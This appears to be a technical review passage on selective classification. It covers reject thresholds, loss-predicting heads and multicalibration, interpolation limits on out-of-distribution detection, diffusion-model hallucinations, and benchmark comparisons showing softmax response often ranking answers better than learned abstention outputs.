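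Errors in the estimates do little harm if the scores stay in the right order. If a network reports 0.95 when it is right 85% of the time and 0.80 when it is right 70% of the time, its scores are too high, but moving the threshold is enough to fix that. If the order is wrong, a single threshold will discard some answers before less reliable ones. This happens if "dog" answers with a score of 0.90 are right 70% of the time, while "cat" answers with a score of 0.85 are right 85% of the time.

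*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would fix the cat and dog example using only the network's own outputs. They would not help if the network were overconfident only about small fluffy dogs, since these share a threshold with all other dogs. A head that takes the features as input might distinguish the small fluffy ones.

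Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, separate this kind of mistake from others. They compare a network's accuracy at each coverage with that of an oracle that declines wrong answers before right ones, and they bound the gap by a sum of several terms. Three of the terms come from label noise, the classifier's distance from the best possible classifier, and the limited size of the test set. Another, the ranking error, is the accuracy lost only because the network chooses the wrong inputs to answer. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order can't reduce it.

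An extra output would have to reduce the ranking error to be useful as a selector. But Rabanser and Papernot note that when the confidence score is softmax response, better estimates of the class probabilities tend to improve the ranking too. Improving the classifier can therefore reduce two of the error terms at once.

The best selector for an imperfect network does need information that the network's scores lack. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) considers a fixed model and the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The average loss on an input is the sum of the uncertainty in the true label and the divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on an input that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the label uncertainty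 is 0.69, the divergence is 0.51, and the average loss is 1.20. An estimate based only on the network's scores would be 0.33. The disagreement over extra outputs is therefore about whether a separate output can learn information about the loss that the class scores lack.

### The theorem on predicting a network's loss

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) answers that question for problems with two classes. Let y be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and let s be the probability the network assigns to "cat". The squared loss on an image is (y − s)². If 70% of the images given a probability of 0.7 show cats, the loss is 0.09 on each cat and 0.49 on each dog, an average of 0.21. In general, the average loss would be s(1 − s) if the network's probabilities were correct. This value is the network's self-estimate.

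The advantage of a loss predictor is the self-estimate's mean squared error minus the predictor's own, so a positive advantage means the predictor estimates the loss better than the self-estimate does. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access and match each to a kind of fault in the network.

| What the loss predictor reads | What it must find to gain an advantage |
|---|---|
| The stated probability only | A calibration error: for example, only 60% of the images with a stated probability of 0.7 show cats |
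| The stated probability and the input | A multicalibration error: the stated probabilities are wrong within some subgroup of inputs |
| The stated probability, the input and a learned representation of it | The same kind of error within subgroups that the representation helps to define |

A loss head on the network's shared features belongs in the last row. Those features are computed from the input, so a large enough loss predictor could compute them too. The representation could also come from outside the network, such as from another model or a human expert, and contain information that can't be computed from the input.

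The proof rests on one identity:

(y − s)² − s(1 − s) = (y − s)(1 − 2s)

The left side is the error of the self-estimate, and the right side is the error of the stated probability multiplied by a number that depends only on s. Any pattern in the self-estimate's errors is therefore also a pattern in the probability's errors.

Suppose a loss predictor adds an adjustment δ(x) to the self-estimate. Its advantage is then

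2·E[δ(x)(1 − 2s)(y − s)] − E[δ(x)²]

where E stands for the average over inputs and labels. The last term can only reduce the advantage, so a positive advantage requires a positive first term. In other words, the errors y − s must be correlated with δ(x)(1 − 2s), a quantity that anyone can compute from what the loss predictor reads. Multicalibration rules out such correlations. It requires the average of w(x)(y − s) to be close to zero for every weighting function w in a chosen family, such as functions that pick out subgroups.

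By the theorem, if a loss predictor has advantage α, the multicalibration error is at least α/2, so an advantage of 0.01 guarantees an error of at least 0.005. Conversely, if the correlation above has size β for some adjustment, a loss predictor that blends this adjustment with the self-estimate has an advantage of at least β². A correlation of 0.1 thus guarantees an advantage of at least 0.01.

### Two groups with the same score

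Suppose a network gives every image in two equal-sized groups a 0.7 probability of showing a cat. In one group, 90% of the images show cats, and in the other, 50% do. The network is calibrated overall, because 70% of all the images show cats. Its self-estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both groups.

The true average loss is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13 in the first group and 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29 in the second. The best estimate from a loss predictor that uses only the stated probability is 0.21 for both groups. A head that also has access to the group can learn the values 0.13 and 0.29. Both differ from the self-estimate of 0.21 by 0.08, so the head's advantage is 0.08², or 0.0064.

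The head has found something real, and it would let the network decline the second group first. But its output also shows how to correct the network. If the predicted loss is L, the true share of cats is

(s² − L)/(2s − 1)

which gives (0.49 − 0.13)/0.4 = 0.9 for the first group and (0.49 − 0.29)/0.4 = 0.5 for the second. With these corrected probabilities, the self-estimates become 0.09 and 0.25, and they are accurate. The ranking is the same as the head's, and the average loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17. A head that only flags the second group leaves the loss on each image as it was.

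The formula fails at s = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 whether the image shows a cat or a dog. A network that output 0.5 for every image would have a perfect self-estimate even if every image showed a cat. The problem is nearly as bad close to 0.5. When the network outputs 0.55, an error of 0.2 in that probability changes the average loss by only 0.02. So if a loss predictor fails to beat the self-estimate in this range, that is poor evidence that the probabilities are right. Gollakota and colleagues suggest training loss predictors for several loss functions that miss errors at different probabilities.

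### The experiments

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two tabular datasets, one on credit defaults and one on a bank's marketing calls. They trained six kinds of base model, including logistic regression, random forests and a neural network with three hidden layers. For each dataset they defined 13 or 15 subgroups by features such as occupation, education and gender, and took the largest calibration error in any subgroup as the model's multicalibration error. They then trained four kinds of loss predictor, which used the input and the base model's predicted probability.

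All four kinds of loss predictor had a larger advantage over models with a larger multicalibration error. In a second comparison, which used a neural network as the loss predictor, the advantage over a poorly calibrated model was larger on the subgroups where that model had a larger calibration error. The logistic regression, random forest and neural network models were well calibrated overall, and the loss predictor had a negligible advantage over them even within subgroups.

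These results fit the theorem, but they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in image networks, because the datasets were tables with a modest number of columns and none of the loss predictors used a network's internal features.

A small advantage can also matter more for selection than it appears to. Suppose a network's confidence is 0.95 on a group that makes up 2% of its inputs, but it is right on only 60% of that group. Its error rate on all other inputs is 2%. A head that predicts the loss in this group correctly, and agrees with the self-estimate elsewhere, has an advantage of only about 0.002. Yet declining to answer on the group would reduce the error rate on answered inputs from 2.8% to 2.0%.

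### What follows for a network with two heads

Gollakota and colleagues conclude that in a network with a prediction head and a loss head, either the loss head has little advantage over the self-estimate, or it has exposed a multicalibration error in the prediction head. They would want the loss head of a fully trained network to be nearly redundant.

Ordinary training already removes the simplest errors that a loss head could find. At the minimum of the usual classification loss, the product of y − s and any one last-layer feature averages zero over the training data. The class layer computes only weighted sums of these features, so a small loss head on the same features has to find a pattern that those sums could not capture. Such patterns may well exist, but a more flexible class layer could use them too.

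The network's own scores are also more practical when users weigh mistakes differently. A clinic might treat a missed tumour as ten times worse than a false alarm, while a research registry might weigh the two equally. Each would need its own loss head, but anyone can calculate the self-estimate for any loss from the stated probability, without further training. Gollakota and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn one network whose self-estimates nearly match the best loss predictor in a given family for a range of losses at once. They assume a learning method that can reliably find the kinds of patterns the family contains.

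The conclusion applies to a finished network, so it leaves open whether a second head improves training. Gollakota and colleagues compare the loss head to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which tries to tell real images from those another network produces. Ideally, the discriminator should no longer be able to tell the difference by the end of training, but its earlier successes improved the images. A similar benefit from a second head would fit Liu and colleagues' claim that their abstention class mainly helps the network learn better features.

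A loss predictor can have a lasting advantage if it has information that the network lacks. For example, a hospital might use a network that someone else trained on X-rays, and also have the patients' histories and a doctor's notes. Even a network that makes the best possible use of the X-ray can be wrong about patients with a particular history, and the hospital could use the histories to predict these errors or correct the network's probabilities. Rabanser gets extra information from the training process by saving copies of the network along the way and checking how much their predictions for an input disagree. A head that reads only the final network's shared features has neither source of information.

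In some tasks, like the concrete-strength predictions described earlier, a network's ordinary output includes no estimate of how reliable it is. Segment Anything, a widely used model that outlines the objects in an image, has an extra output that predicts how much its outline will overlap with the true one. The model has no other measure of confidence comparable to a classifier's class probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* offers two algorithms for learning an uncertainty score, both for such tasks and for classification, and proves that they would learn the right score given unlimited data.

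With more than two classes, a loss head's output is also harder to turn into a correction. If the network labels a picture "cat" and the predicted loss is high, the answer is probably wrong, but the loss doesn't show whether "dog" or "fox" should gain the missing probability. Gollakota and colleagues say that many of their results extend to more than two classes, but the simple conversion from a loss to a corrected probability does not.

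Finally, the theorem averages only over inputs from the same source as the labelled data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs could have no multicalibration error on cats and dogs and still give an aeroplane a score of 0.97. The theorem does not limit that score or a loss head's output for the same picture.

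## The case that interpolation limits any learned output

An extra output would be especially useful on inputs that the theorem on loss predictors doesn't cover, such as the aeroplane. According to the interpolation argument, if that output is trained only on cats and dogs, the network fills in its value for such inputs the same way it fills in the class scores, so designers can't count on it to flag them.

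### Four points on a line

Suppose a network takes a single number x as input. The training examples at −2 and −1 have label 0, and those at 1 and 2 have label 1. A class output learns these labels. An extra "don't know" output should be 0 for known inputs and 1 for unknown ones. All four examples are known, so its target is 0 on each.

If the network joins the training points with straight lines, the class output is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 0, halfway across the gap, it is 0.5, which indicates complete uncertainty between the two labels. The "don't know" output is 0 at all four training points, so it is 0 everywhere and gives no warning of the gap.

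A designer might respond by adding examples at −6 and 6 with the target "unknown". The table shows the outputs before and after this change.

| x | Class output | "Don't know", four known examples | "Don't know", with unknowns at −6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The extra output now reaches 0.5 at −4 and 4, but it is still 0 at x = 0, because the network interpolates between the known examples at −1 and 1, where the output is 0. An "unknown" example at 0 would fix this, but the designer would have to know about the gap to put one there.

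The class output's warning also depends on the labels. In the original example, the class output drops to 0.5 only because the labels on the two sides of the gap differ. If all four labels were 1, the class output would be 1 everywhere, and neither output would signal the gap, even though it would be just as wide.

### Why straight lines, and how far they carry

Many different curves pass through the four points. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, studied which of them a network prefers if its training keeps the weights small, as is common practice. They considered ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, and measured the size of a network by the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the constant terms called biases. The smallest size that can produce a function f is

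max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|)

The first term is the total amount by which the slope changes. The class output's slope goes from 0 to 0.5 at x = −1 and back to 0 at x = 1, so the first term is 1. The second term is 0, because the curve is flat at both ends. Extra wiggles would change the slope more and need larger weights. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the points with straight lines always achieves the minimum, though other curves can achieve it too.

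*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes when ties are possible. If the line through the points bends upwards at two neighbouring examples, the network can spread the bending across the gap between them without increasing the weight penalty. If it bends upwards at one and downwards at the other, the network must use a straight line between them. The class output bends upwards at −1 and downwards at 1, so a straight line is the only solution across that gap. Hanin's conditions also force straight lines everywhere for the "don't know" output, both with the four known examples and after the designer adds the unknowns at −6 and 6.

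These results are for networks with a single output. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) studied several outputs on one shared hidden layer, which is closer to a network with an added head. Straight lines are again always a solution. The change in slope at each example can be written as a list with one number per output, and straight lines are the only solution unless the lists at two neighbouring examples point in the same direction. In the four-point example, the lists are (0.5, 0) at x = −1 and (−0.5, 0) at x = 1. These point in opposite directions, so straight lines are the only solution for the two outputs together. Nakhleh and colleagues also show that with several outputs, there is almost never more than one solution. In this setting, adding a head therefore leaves the network less freedom in how it fills gaps.

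The theory covers networks of any width but with only one hidden layer, and it assumes that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Hanin considers this assumption plausible but leaves it as an open problem. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, both reached the minimum weight size but produced different curves, because more than one curve through those points has that minimum. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the analysis to several inputs, still with one hidden layer. With several inputs, the result of Nakhleh and colleagues holds only approximately. None of this work proves that a deep image network interpolates linearly between photographs.

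The flat "don't know" output depends much less on the theory. When every target is 0, a head with zero weights fits them all exactly and ignores its input, however many layers come before it. No other head has smaller weights. SelectiveNet and the abstention classes avoid this problem because their training signal comes from the classification loss, which varies between examples, although only among familiar ones.

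### The ratio missing from the training data

To decide whether to answer an input x, a system needs to know how likely x is under the outside source relative to the training source. If p_out(x) and p_in(x) are the probability densities of x under the two sources, the missing quantity is the ratio

r = p_out(x)/p_in(x)

Suppose a share π of all inputs comes from outside. The chance of receiving x from outside is proportional to π·p_out(x), and the chance of receiving it from the training source is proportional to (1 − π)·p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives

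P(outside | x) = πr/(πr + 1 − π)

If every answer to an outside input is wrong, and an answer to a familiar input is wrong with probability 1 − p_max, the expected cost of answering is

P(outside | x) + (1 − P(outside | x))(1 − p_max)

Suppose 10% of inputs come from outside and the top class probability is 0.99. If r is 0.1, the chance that x came from outside is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, and the expected loss from answering is about 0.02. If r is 9, the chance is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 and the expected loss is about 0.51. Under Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the system should answer when r is below about 2.1 and abstain when it is above, so it should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. The system can't distinguish these cases from the class probability, which is 0.99 in both and could be exactly right for familiar inputs.

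Li and colleagues point out that the density of the training source doesn't determine this ratio. In their example, training inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and outside inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2). The points x = 2 and x = −2 are equally likely under the training source, but the ratio is about 7.4 at the first and 0.0025 at the second. If the outside source were centred at −2 instead, these two values would swap while the training data stayed the same, so even unlimited training data can't determine the ratio.

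A better model of the training data can even be worse at detecting outside inputs. In the bell-curve example, the best-fitting model is centred at 0, so its density is the same at x = 2 and x = −2. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would rank the outside inputs better, because its density falls steadily as x increases and the ratio rises. Li and colleagues found something similar in a ResNet-50 image network. They fitted a density model to the network's features for familiar images, and detection of outside images steadily improved as they gradually made the fit worse.

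An extra output trained on both familiar and outside examples can estimate a ratio, but only for the outside source that supplied those examples.

### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected

Suppose all four labels in the one-dimensional example are 1. Inputs near 0 might come from the training source and have label 1, but be missing from the sample by chance. Or they might come from an outside source and have no correct answer. The four training examples could be the same in both cases, so any learner, whether or not it interpolates linearly, would treat x = 0 the same way in both and be wrong in one.

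Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of argument into a general theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their learner receives examples only from the training source, but it must classify familiar inputs correctly and put everything else in one additional class. They consider a family of possible situations, each pairing a training source with an outside source. They call detection learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as the training set grows.

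"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection isn't learnable if there are no restrictions on the source of the training inputs and the source of outside inputs, because the two may then overlap. If both can produce the same input, the right decision depends on their relative likelihood of producing it and on the share of inputs that come from outside, and neither can be determined from the training data. Even without overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.

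Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection is learnable, such as when the outside images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that designers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It allows the number of examples needed to depend on the sources, so a complicated training source can require more than a simple one. Lack of overlap is still not enough for detection under this weaker requirement, but several further conditions make detection possible.

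| What the designer knows, besides the lack of overlap | Learnable if the number of examples needed can depend on the sources? | Learnable with one number of examples for all sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| The sources are at least some known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the training source's width has a known limit |
| One of the two sources has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same limit |
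| The training source fills a region without dents | No, with two or more input dimensions | No |
| The same, and the training source has a density | Yes | No |

When the sources are more than a known distance τ apart, any input within τ of a training example must be familiar, so the system accepts those inputs and flags all others. With τ = 0.5 in the one-dimensional example, it accepts inputs from −2.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2.5. It flags x = 0 whatever the labels are, which neither of the two learned outputs can do.

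The rule works because the designer supplies τ, which amounts to an assumption about the outside source. The rule also rejects familiar inputs until the training set has an example near almost all of them, which can take an enormous number of examples when inputs have many dimensions. For example, dividing each side of a 100-dimensional cube in half creates about 10^30 cells. Practical methods usually measure distance between learned features instead of pixels, so their success depends on which features the network has learned.

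### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of cats, aeroplanes and trucks, and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. To test whether it could flag dogs as unfamiliar, they measured how far each image's features lay from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Training had rewarded the network for distinguishing cats from vehicles, which it could probably do using features that dogs share, such as fur and four legs.

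If a dog and a cat have the same features, any head that takes those features as input gives them the same output. Training the head together with the rest of the network could change the features, but only if separating dogs from cats lowers the loss on the training data. A two-dimensional map can't fully establish that the features overlap, because the network has 512 features and the dog and cat could differ in ways the map doesn't show.

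To check for such hidden differences, Li and colleagues collected features for familiar images and for images from three outside collections, using four networks trained on ImageNet: two ResNets and two vision transformers (a newer type of image network). They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the two groups. The oracle had information that a real detector would lack, yet it still could not cleanly separate the harder outside collections from the familiar images.

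The oracle test by Li and colleagues is good evidence that the features lack an easily usable signal, and a small head would have difficulty finding a signal in them. They also call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That claim is too strong, because their oracle could draw only a flat boundary through the feature space, and a more flexible classifier might separate the groups better.

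Even when the features contain a useful difference, a detector must distinguish it from many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues used outside images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one outside collection made detection worse on the others. The best way to measure unfamiliarity therefore depends on the outside source, as the ratio r does.

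Larger networks learn more features, and both kinds of error shrink as networks grow. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes on ImageNet and similar images from outside its classes. The largest, a vision transformer trained on images from across the internet, still had an oracle error above 5%. The best practical detector's error was considerably larger, mostly because of irrelevant features. Scale therefore helps considerably more than the interpolation argument alone might suggest, but it did not remove the problem in these tests.

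### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Detectors based on the class scores depend on the same features, and the scores measure label uncertainty, which is high for some familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with outside images, score-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6. These detectors tend to flag a cluttered but ordinary photograph as unfamiliar.

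Accepting an outside input is more dangerous than rejecting a familiar one. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks and set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, score-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of outside images. If 100 of 1,000 inputs come from outside, a detector with these rates would accept 855 familiar inputs and more than 60 outside ones. Outside inputs would then make up at least about 6.6% of the answered inputs, compared with 10% if the network answered everything.

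Combining feature distances with class scores could improve detection if the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to softmax response. The combination improved detection for some networks on a collection of texture images, but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. This fits the view that two outputs from the same features will often miss the same unfamiliar inputs.

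These experiments test scores computed from ordinary classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about a separate head that learns to flag unfamiliar inputs. Such a head could use the features differently from both the class scores and the Mahalanobis distance. But the oracle test suggests it would still need outside examples to learn which features matter, and Li and colleagues found that adding an "unknown" class helped mainly when the test images resembled that class's training examples.

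### Samples that fall between the examples

Image generators show more directly how networks fill the gaps between training examples, because researchers can inspect the images they produce. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a network estimates how to change the image to make it more probable.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on single numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05, so almost no training data fell near 1.5 or 2.5. Yet some of the 100 million samples they generated fell in these gaps. More training data made such samples rarer, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 reduced the number between it and the second. In two dimensions, the stray samples appeared only between neighbouring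 clusters.

The cause is similar to the straight line in the four-point example. Just below 1.5, the correct direction points towards 1 with a strength of about 0.5/0.05² = 200, and just above 1.5, it points towards 2 with the same strength. The change from −200 to +200 happens almost entirely within 0.01 of the midpoint. The network learned a smoother change, so samples near the middle were pushed too weakly and could get stuck there. When Aithal and colleagues used the correct directions instead of the learned ones, no samples fell between the clusters.

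Aithal and colleagues saw similar behaviour in images. One training set contained triangles, squares and pentagons, with at most one of each shape per image, but about 5% of the generated images contained two of the same shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers. Interpolation is a less certain explanation for the extra fingers, because the researchers could not compare the model with the true distribution of hand photographs.

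A diffusion model also predicts the finished image at each step, and Aithal and colleagues found that these predictions tended to keep changing for samples that ended up in a gap. They used the variance of the predictions to filter out bad samples. On the clusters and shapes, the filter removed 95% to 96% of the bad samples and kept 95% to 98% of the good ones. On about 130 images of hands they labelled by eye, it removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones. The filter needs no extra output, since it uses predictions the model already makes.

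Most of the images are good, so even an accurate filter discards many good ones. If 5% of 1,000 shape images are bad, a filter that removes 95% of the bad images and keeps 95% of the good ones discards about 48 of each.

A later test found the filter much less useful. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) discarded the 10% of samples with the highest variance. This removed about 12% and 18% of the bad samples in two shape datasets and 9% in a dataset of hands, while discarding samples at random would have removed about 10%. The comparison with the earlier results isn't exact, because Triaridis and colleagues generated images in as few as 25 steps, while Aithal and colleagues used 1,000 in their shape experiment. But the later test shows that the sampling path does not reliably reveal bad samples at faster, more practical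 settings.

Triaridis and colleagues had more success with a method that changes the samples as the model generates them. At each step, a classifier identifies the most likely class for the unfinished image, and the method pushes the image towards that class. This removed 74% and 73% of the bad samples in the shape datasets and 45% in the hands dataset. The classifier adds information because the designer chooses which classes it distinguishes. For one shape dataset the classes were triangles, squares and pentagons, so the method steered away from mixing different shapes in one image.

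### Gaps that need no flag

Interpolating between training examples is also how networks give correct answers to new inputs. Hanin proves that it works well when the true function changes slowly. Suppose the function's slope never exceeds L and the training set has m evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1. Any network that fits them with the smallest weights is then within 2L/m of the true function everywhere in that range. If L is 1 and m is 100, the error is at most 0.02. No method could improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor using the same information.

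Flagging every gap would therefore discard many correct answers, as would flagging every photograph outside the convex hull. Triaridis and colleagues make a similar point about generated hands. Interpolating between two skin tones in the training set gives a realistic new hand, but interpolating between two finger positions can give a hand with the wrong number of fingers. They want to suppress only the second kind of interpolation.

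Li and colleagues also warn against flagging every difference from the training data. A hospital may want its network to work on scans from another hospital's machine instead of rejecting them all. Designers build image networks so that small changes, such as moving an object within the picture, have little effect on the prediction. The class scores are therefore a poor way to detect those changes, but the network's answers are often still correct.

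Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report are less serious for this reason. They tested a language network trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, score-based detectors also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI, so they completely failed to detect the new source. But the SNLI pairs have correct answers among the same three labels, and the network may well give them.

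Hanin's guarantee assumes that every input in the gap has a correct answer, and that this answer changes slowly across the gap. An input with no correct answer breaks the first assumption. With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, flagging a gap is worthwhile only if the network's answers there would be wrong more than 20% of the time. When all four labels in the one-dimensional example are 1, answering "1" at x = 0 could be right every time or never, and a designer would need knowledge beyond the four examples to decide whether to flag the gap.

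## Does a learned output pick out errors better than the network's own score?

The interpolation argument mainly concerns inputs unlike the training examples. On familiar inputs, the extra output's task is easier: finding the photographs that the network will misclassify. Published error rates were mostly lower for SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training than for softmax response on an ordinary network, but those comparisons changed the classifier and the selector at once.

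### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose network A makes 100 errors on 1,000 images and network B makes 80. Each network's selector declines 200 images, including 70% of those its network gets wrong. A then has 30 errors in 800 answers (3.75%), and B has 24 (3.0%). B's selective error is a fifth lower because B made fewer errors to begin with, although its selector is no better. The simplest way to remove this effect is to rank one trained network's answers twice, once by the extra output and once by softmax response. The answers are then identical, and only the choice of which ones to give differs.

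Tuning can also distort a comparison. Every method has settings, such as the payoff in Deep Gamblers, and if researchers try several values on the test images and report the best result, that result is partly due to luck. Trying more settings for a new method than for older ones similarly favors the new method.

On easy datasets, the methods make too few errors to compare reliably. In the published results for CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, SelectiveNet made only about seven fewer errors than softmax response, and each method's count typically varies by about five by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore added larger and harder datasets. At 80% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training was right more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only about 95% of the time on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

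### Ranking the same answers twice

Feng and colleagues trained the three kinds of network on ImageNet-100, then discarded the selection head or abstention class and ranked the answers by softmax response over the real classes. A designer can make the same change to a network already in use without retraining it.

The table gives error rates in percent, with the spread over three training runs. The plain network is an ordinary classifier with no extra output.

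| Network | Answering everything | 70% coverage, extra output | 70% coverage, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.32 ± 0.14 | – | 2.83 ± 0.12 |
| SelectiveNet | 13.77 ± 0.14 | 3.38 ± 0.21 | 2.21 ± 0.37 |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.49 ± 0.52 | 3.30 ± 0.40 | 2.58 ± 0.21 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 13.58 ± 0.30 | 2.71 ± 0.29 | 2.33 ± 0.19 |

The test set has 5,000 images, so 70% coverage means 3,500 answers. Ranking images by softmax response instead of the learned output cut SelectiveNet's errors from about 118 to 77, Deep Gamblers' from about 116 to 90, and Self-Adaptive Training's from about 95 to 82. The last difference is small compared with the spread between runs, but softmax response also had the lower average error for both Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training at every other coverage tested, from 90% to 10%.

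The evidence against the abstention class is stronger on Food101, which has 25,250 test photographs of 101 dishes. At 70% coverage, softmax response lowered the error of Self-Adaptive Training from 4.89% to 3.52%, or from about 864 errors to 622. The spread over five runs was at most 0.11 points. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 car classes, the error fell from 21.34% to 20.70%, a change well within the spread on that dataset.

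Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10 was an exception. At 70% coverage, selecting predictions with its abstention class gave an error rate of 0.30%, compared with 0.43% for softmax response on the same network, or about 21 errors compared with 30. At 90% coverage, softmax response was slightly better. Feng and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a conclusion. Their table also lists a spread of 0.00 for Deep Gamblers at every coverage, so readers can't use it to judge how much the results vary between runs.

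Feng and colleagues suggest that the extra output does worse because it has its own weights, which can fail to generalise to new images even when the classifier generalises. They show photographs that SelectiveNet's head accepted despite low class scores and a wrong answer, and others that it rejected although the network was confident and right. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the failure is.

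### A training aid that can be dropped afterwards

When they answered everything, all three networks were more accurate (86.2% to 86.5%) than the plain one (85.7%). The extra output may therefore help the network learn, even if it isn't used afterwards. The table below separates this effect from the effect of using the extra output to decide which inputs to answer, at 70% coverage. The first column gives the change in selective error, in percentage points, from the plain network to each of the three, using softmax response for both. The second gives the further change when the extra output replaces softmax response.

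| Network | Training with the extra output | Selecting with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | −0.62 | +1.17 | +0.55 |
| Deep Gamblers | −0.25 | +0.72 | +0.47 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | −0.50 | +0.38 | −0.12 |

When used as designed, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did worse here than a plain network with a threshold on its own score. Self-Adaptive Training did about as well as the plain network.

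Self-Adaptive Training seems to have made the softmax scores better at ranking answers, as well as making the network more accurate. It reduced the error by about 5% when the network answered everything and by about 18% at 70% coverage, and better accuracy alone doesn't explain the larger reduction. SelectiveNet is harder to interpret because it needs a separate network for each coverage. Its 86.2% accuracy comes from a network trained to answer everything, whose training didn't reward declining.

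The benefit also faded at low coverage. At 30% coverage, the plain network's error rate was 0.60%, or about nine errors in 1,500 answers. With softmax response, the error rate was 0.59% for Self-Adaptive Training, 0.64% for SelectiveNet and 0.96% for Deep Gamblers. A SelectiveNet trained for 10% coverage had an error rate of 99%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. Feng and colleagues suspect that such a low target lets the network ignore most training examples with little penalty. Switching to softmax response can't fix this, because the classifier itself has learned almost nothing.

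Changing the loss can also improve the classifier. Feng and colleagues added a small penalty on the entropy of the class probabilities, which pushes the network towards more decisive predictions. They held back a fifth of the ImageNet-100 training images to choose the strength of the penalty. At 70% coverage, the penalty lowered the error of Self-Adaptive Training with softmax response from 2.33% to 1.81%. With the abstention class as selector, the error fell only from 2.71% to 2.61%. On the full ImageNet, the penalty and the switch to softmax response together reduced the error from 13.88% to 12.34%.

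### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, and split the rest between tuning and setting thresholds. They set seven coverage targets from 70% to 99%. To make results comparable across easy and hard datasets, they divided each method's selective error by the error of always guessing the most common class, so lower ratios are better.

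On datasets with more than two classes, the ratio for softmax response fell from 0.197 at 99% coverage to 0.127 at 70%. An ensemble, which averages the softmax responses of ten separately trained networks, did slightly better, going from 0.182 to 0.117, but it takes about ten times as much compute to train. On two-class datasets, the single network and the ensemble had almost the same ratio at 70% coverage, about 0.36, while Deep Gamblers had 0.564.

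Two methods that learn an uncertainty score directly did worst on the datasets with more than two classes. REG learns to predict the loss, and its ratio was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so declining more inputs didn't help. SELE learns to give higher scores to inputs with larger losses, and its ratio fell only from 0.252 to 0.217 over the same range. Both methods train the classifier on half of the training data and save the other half for the uncertainty score. This probably explains much of their disadvantage at 99% coverage, where selection hardly matters, but REG's lack of improvement suggests that it also ranks inputs poorly.

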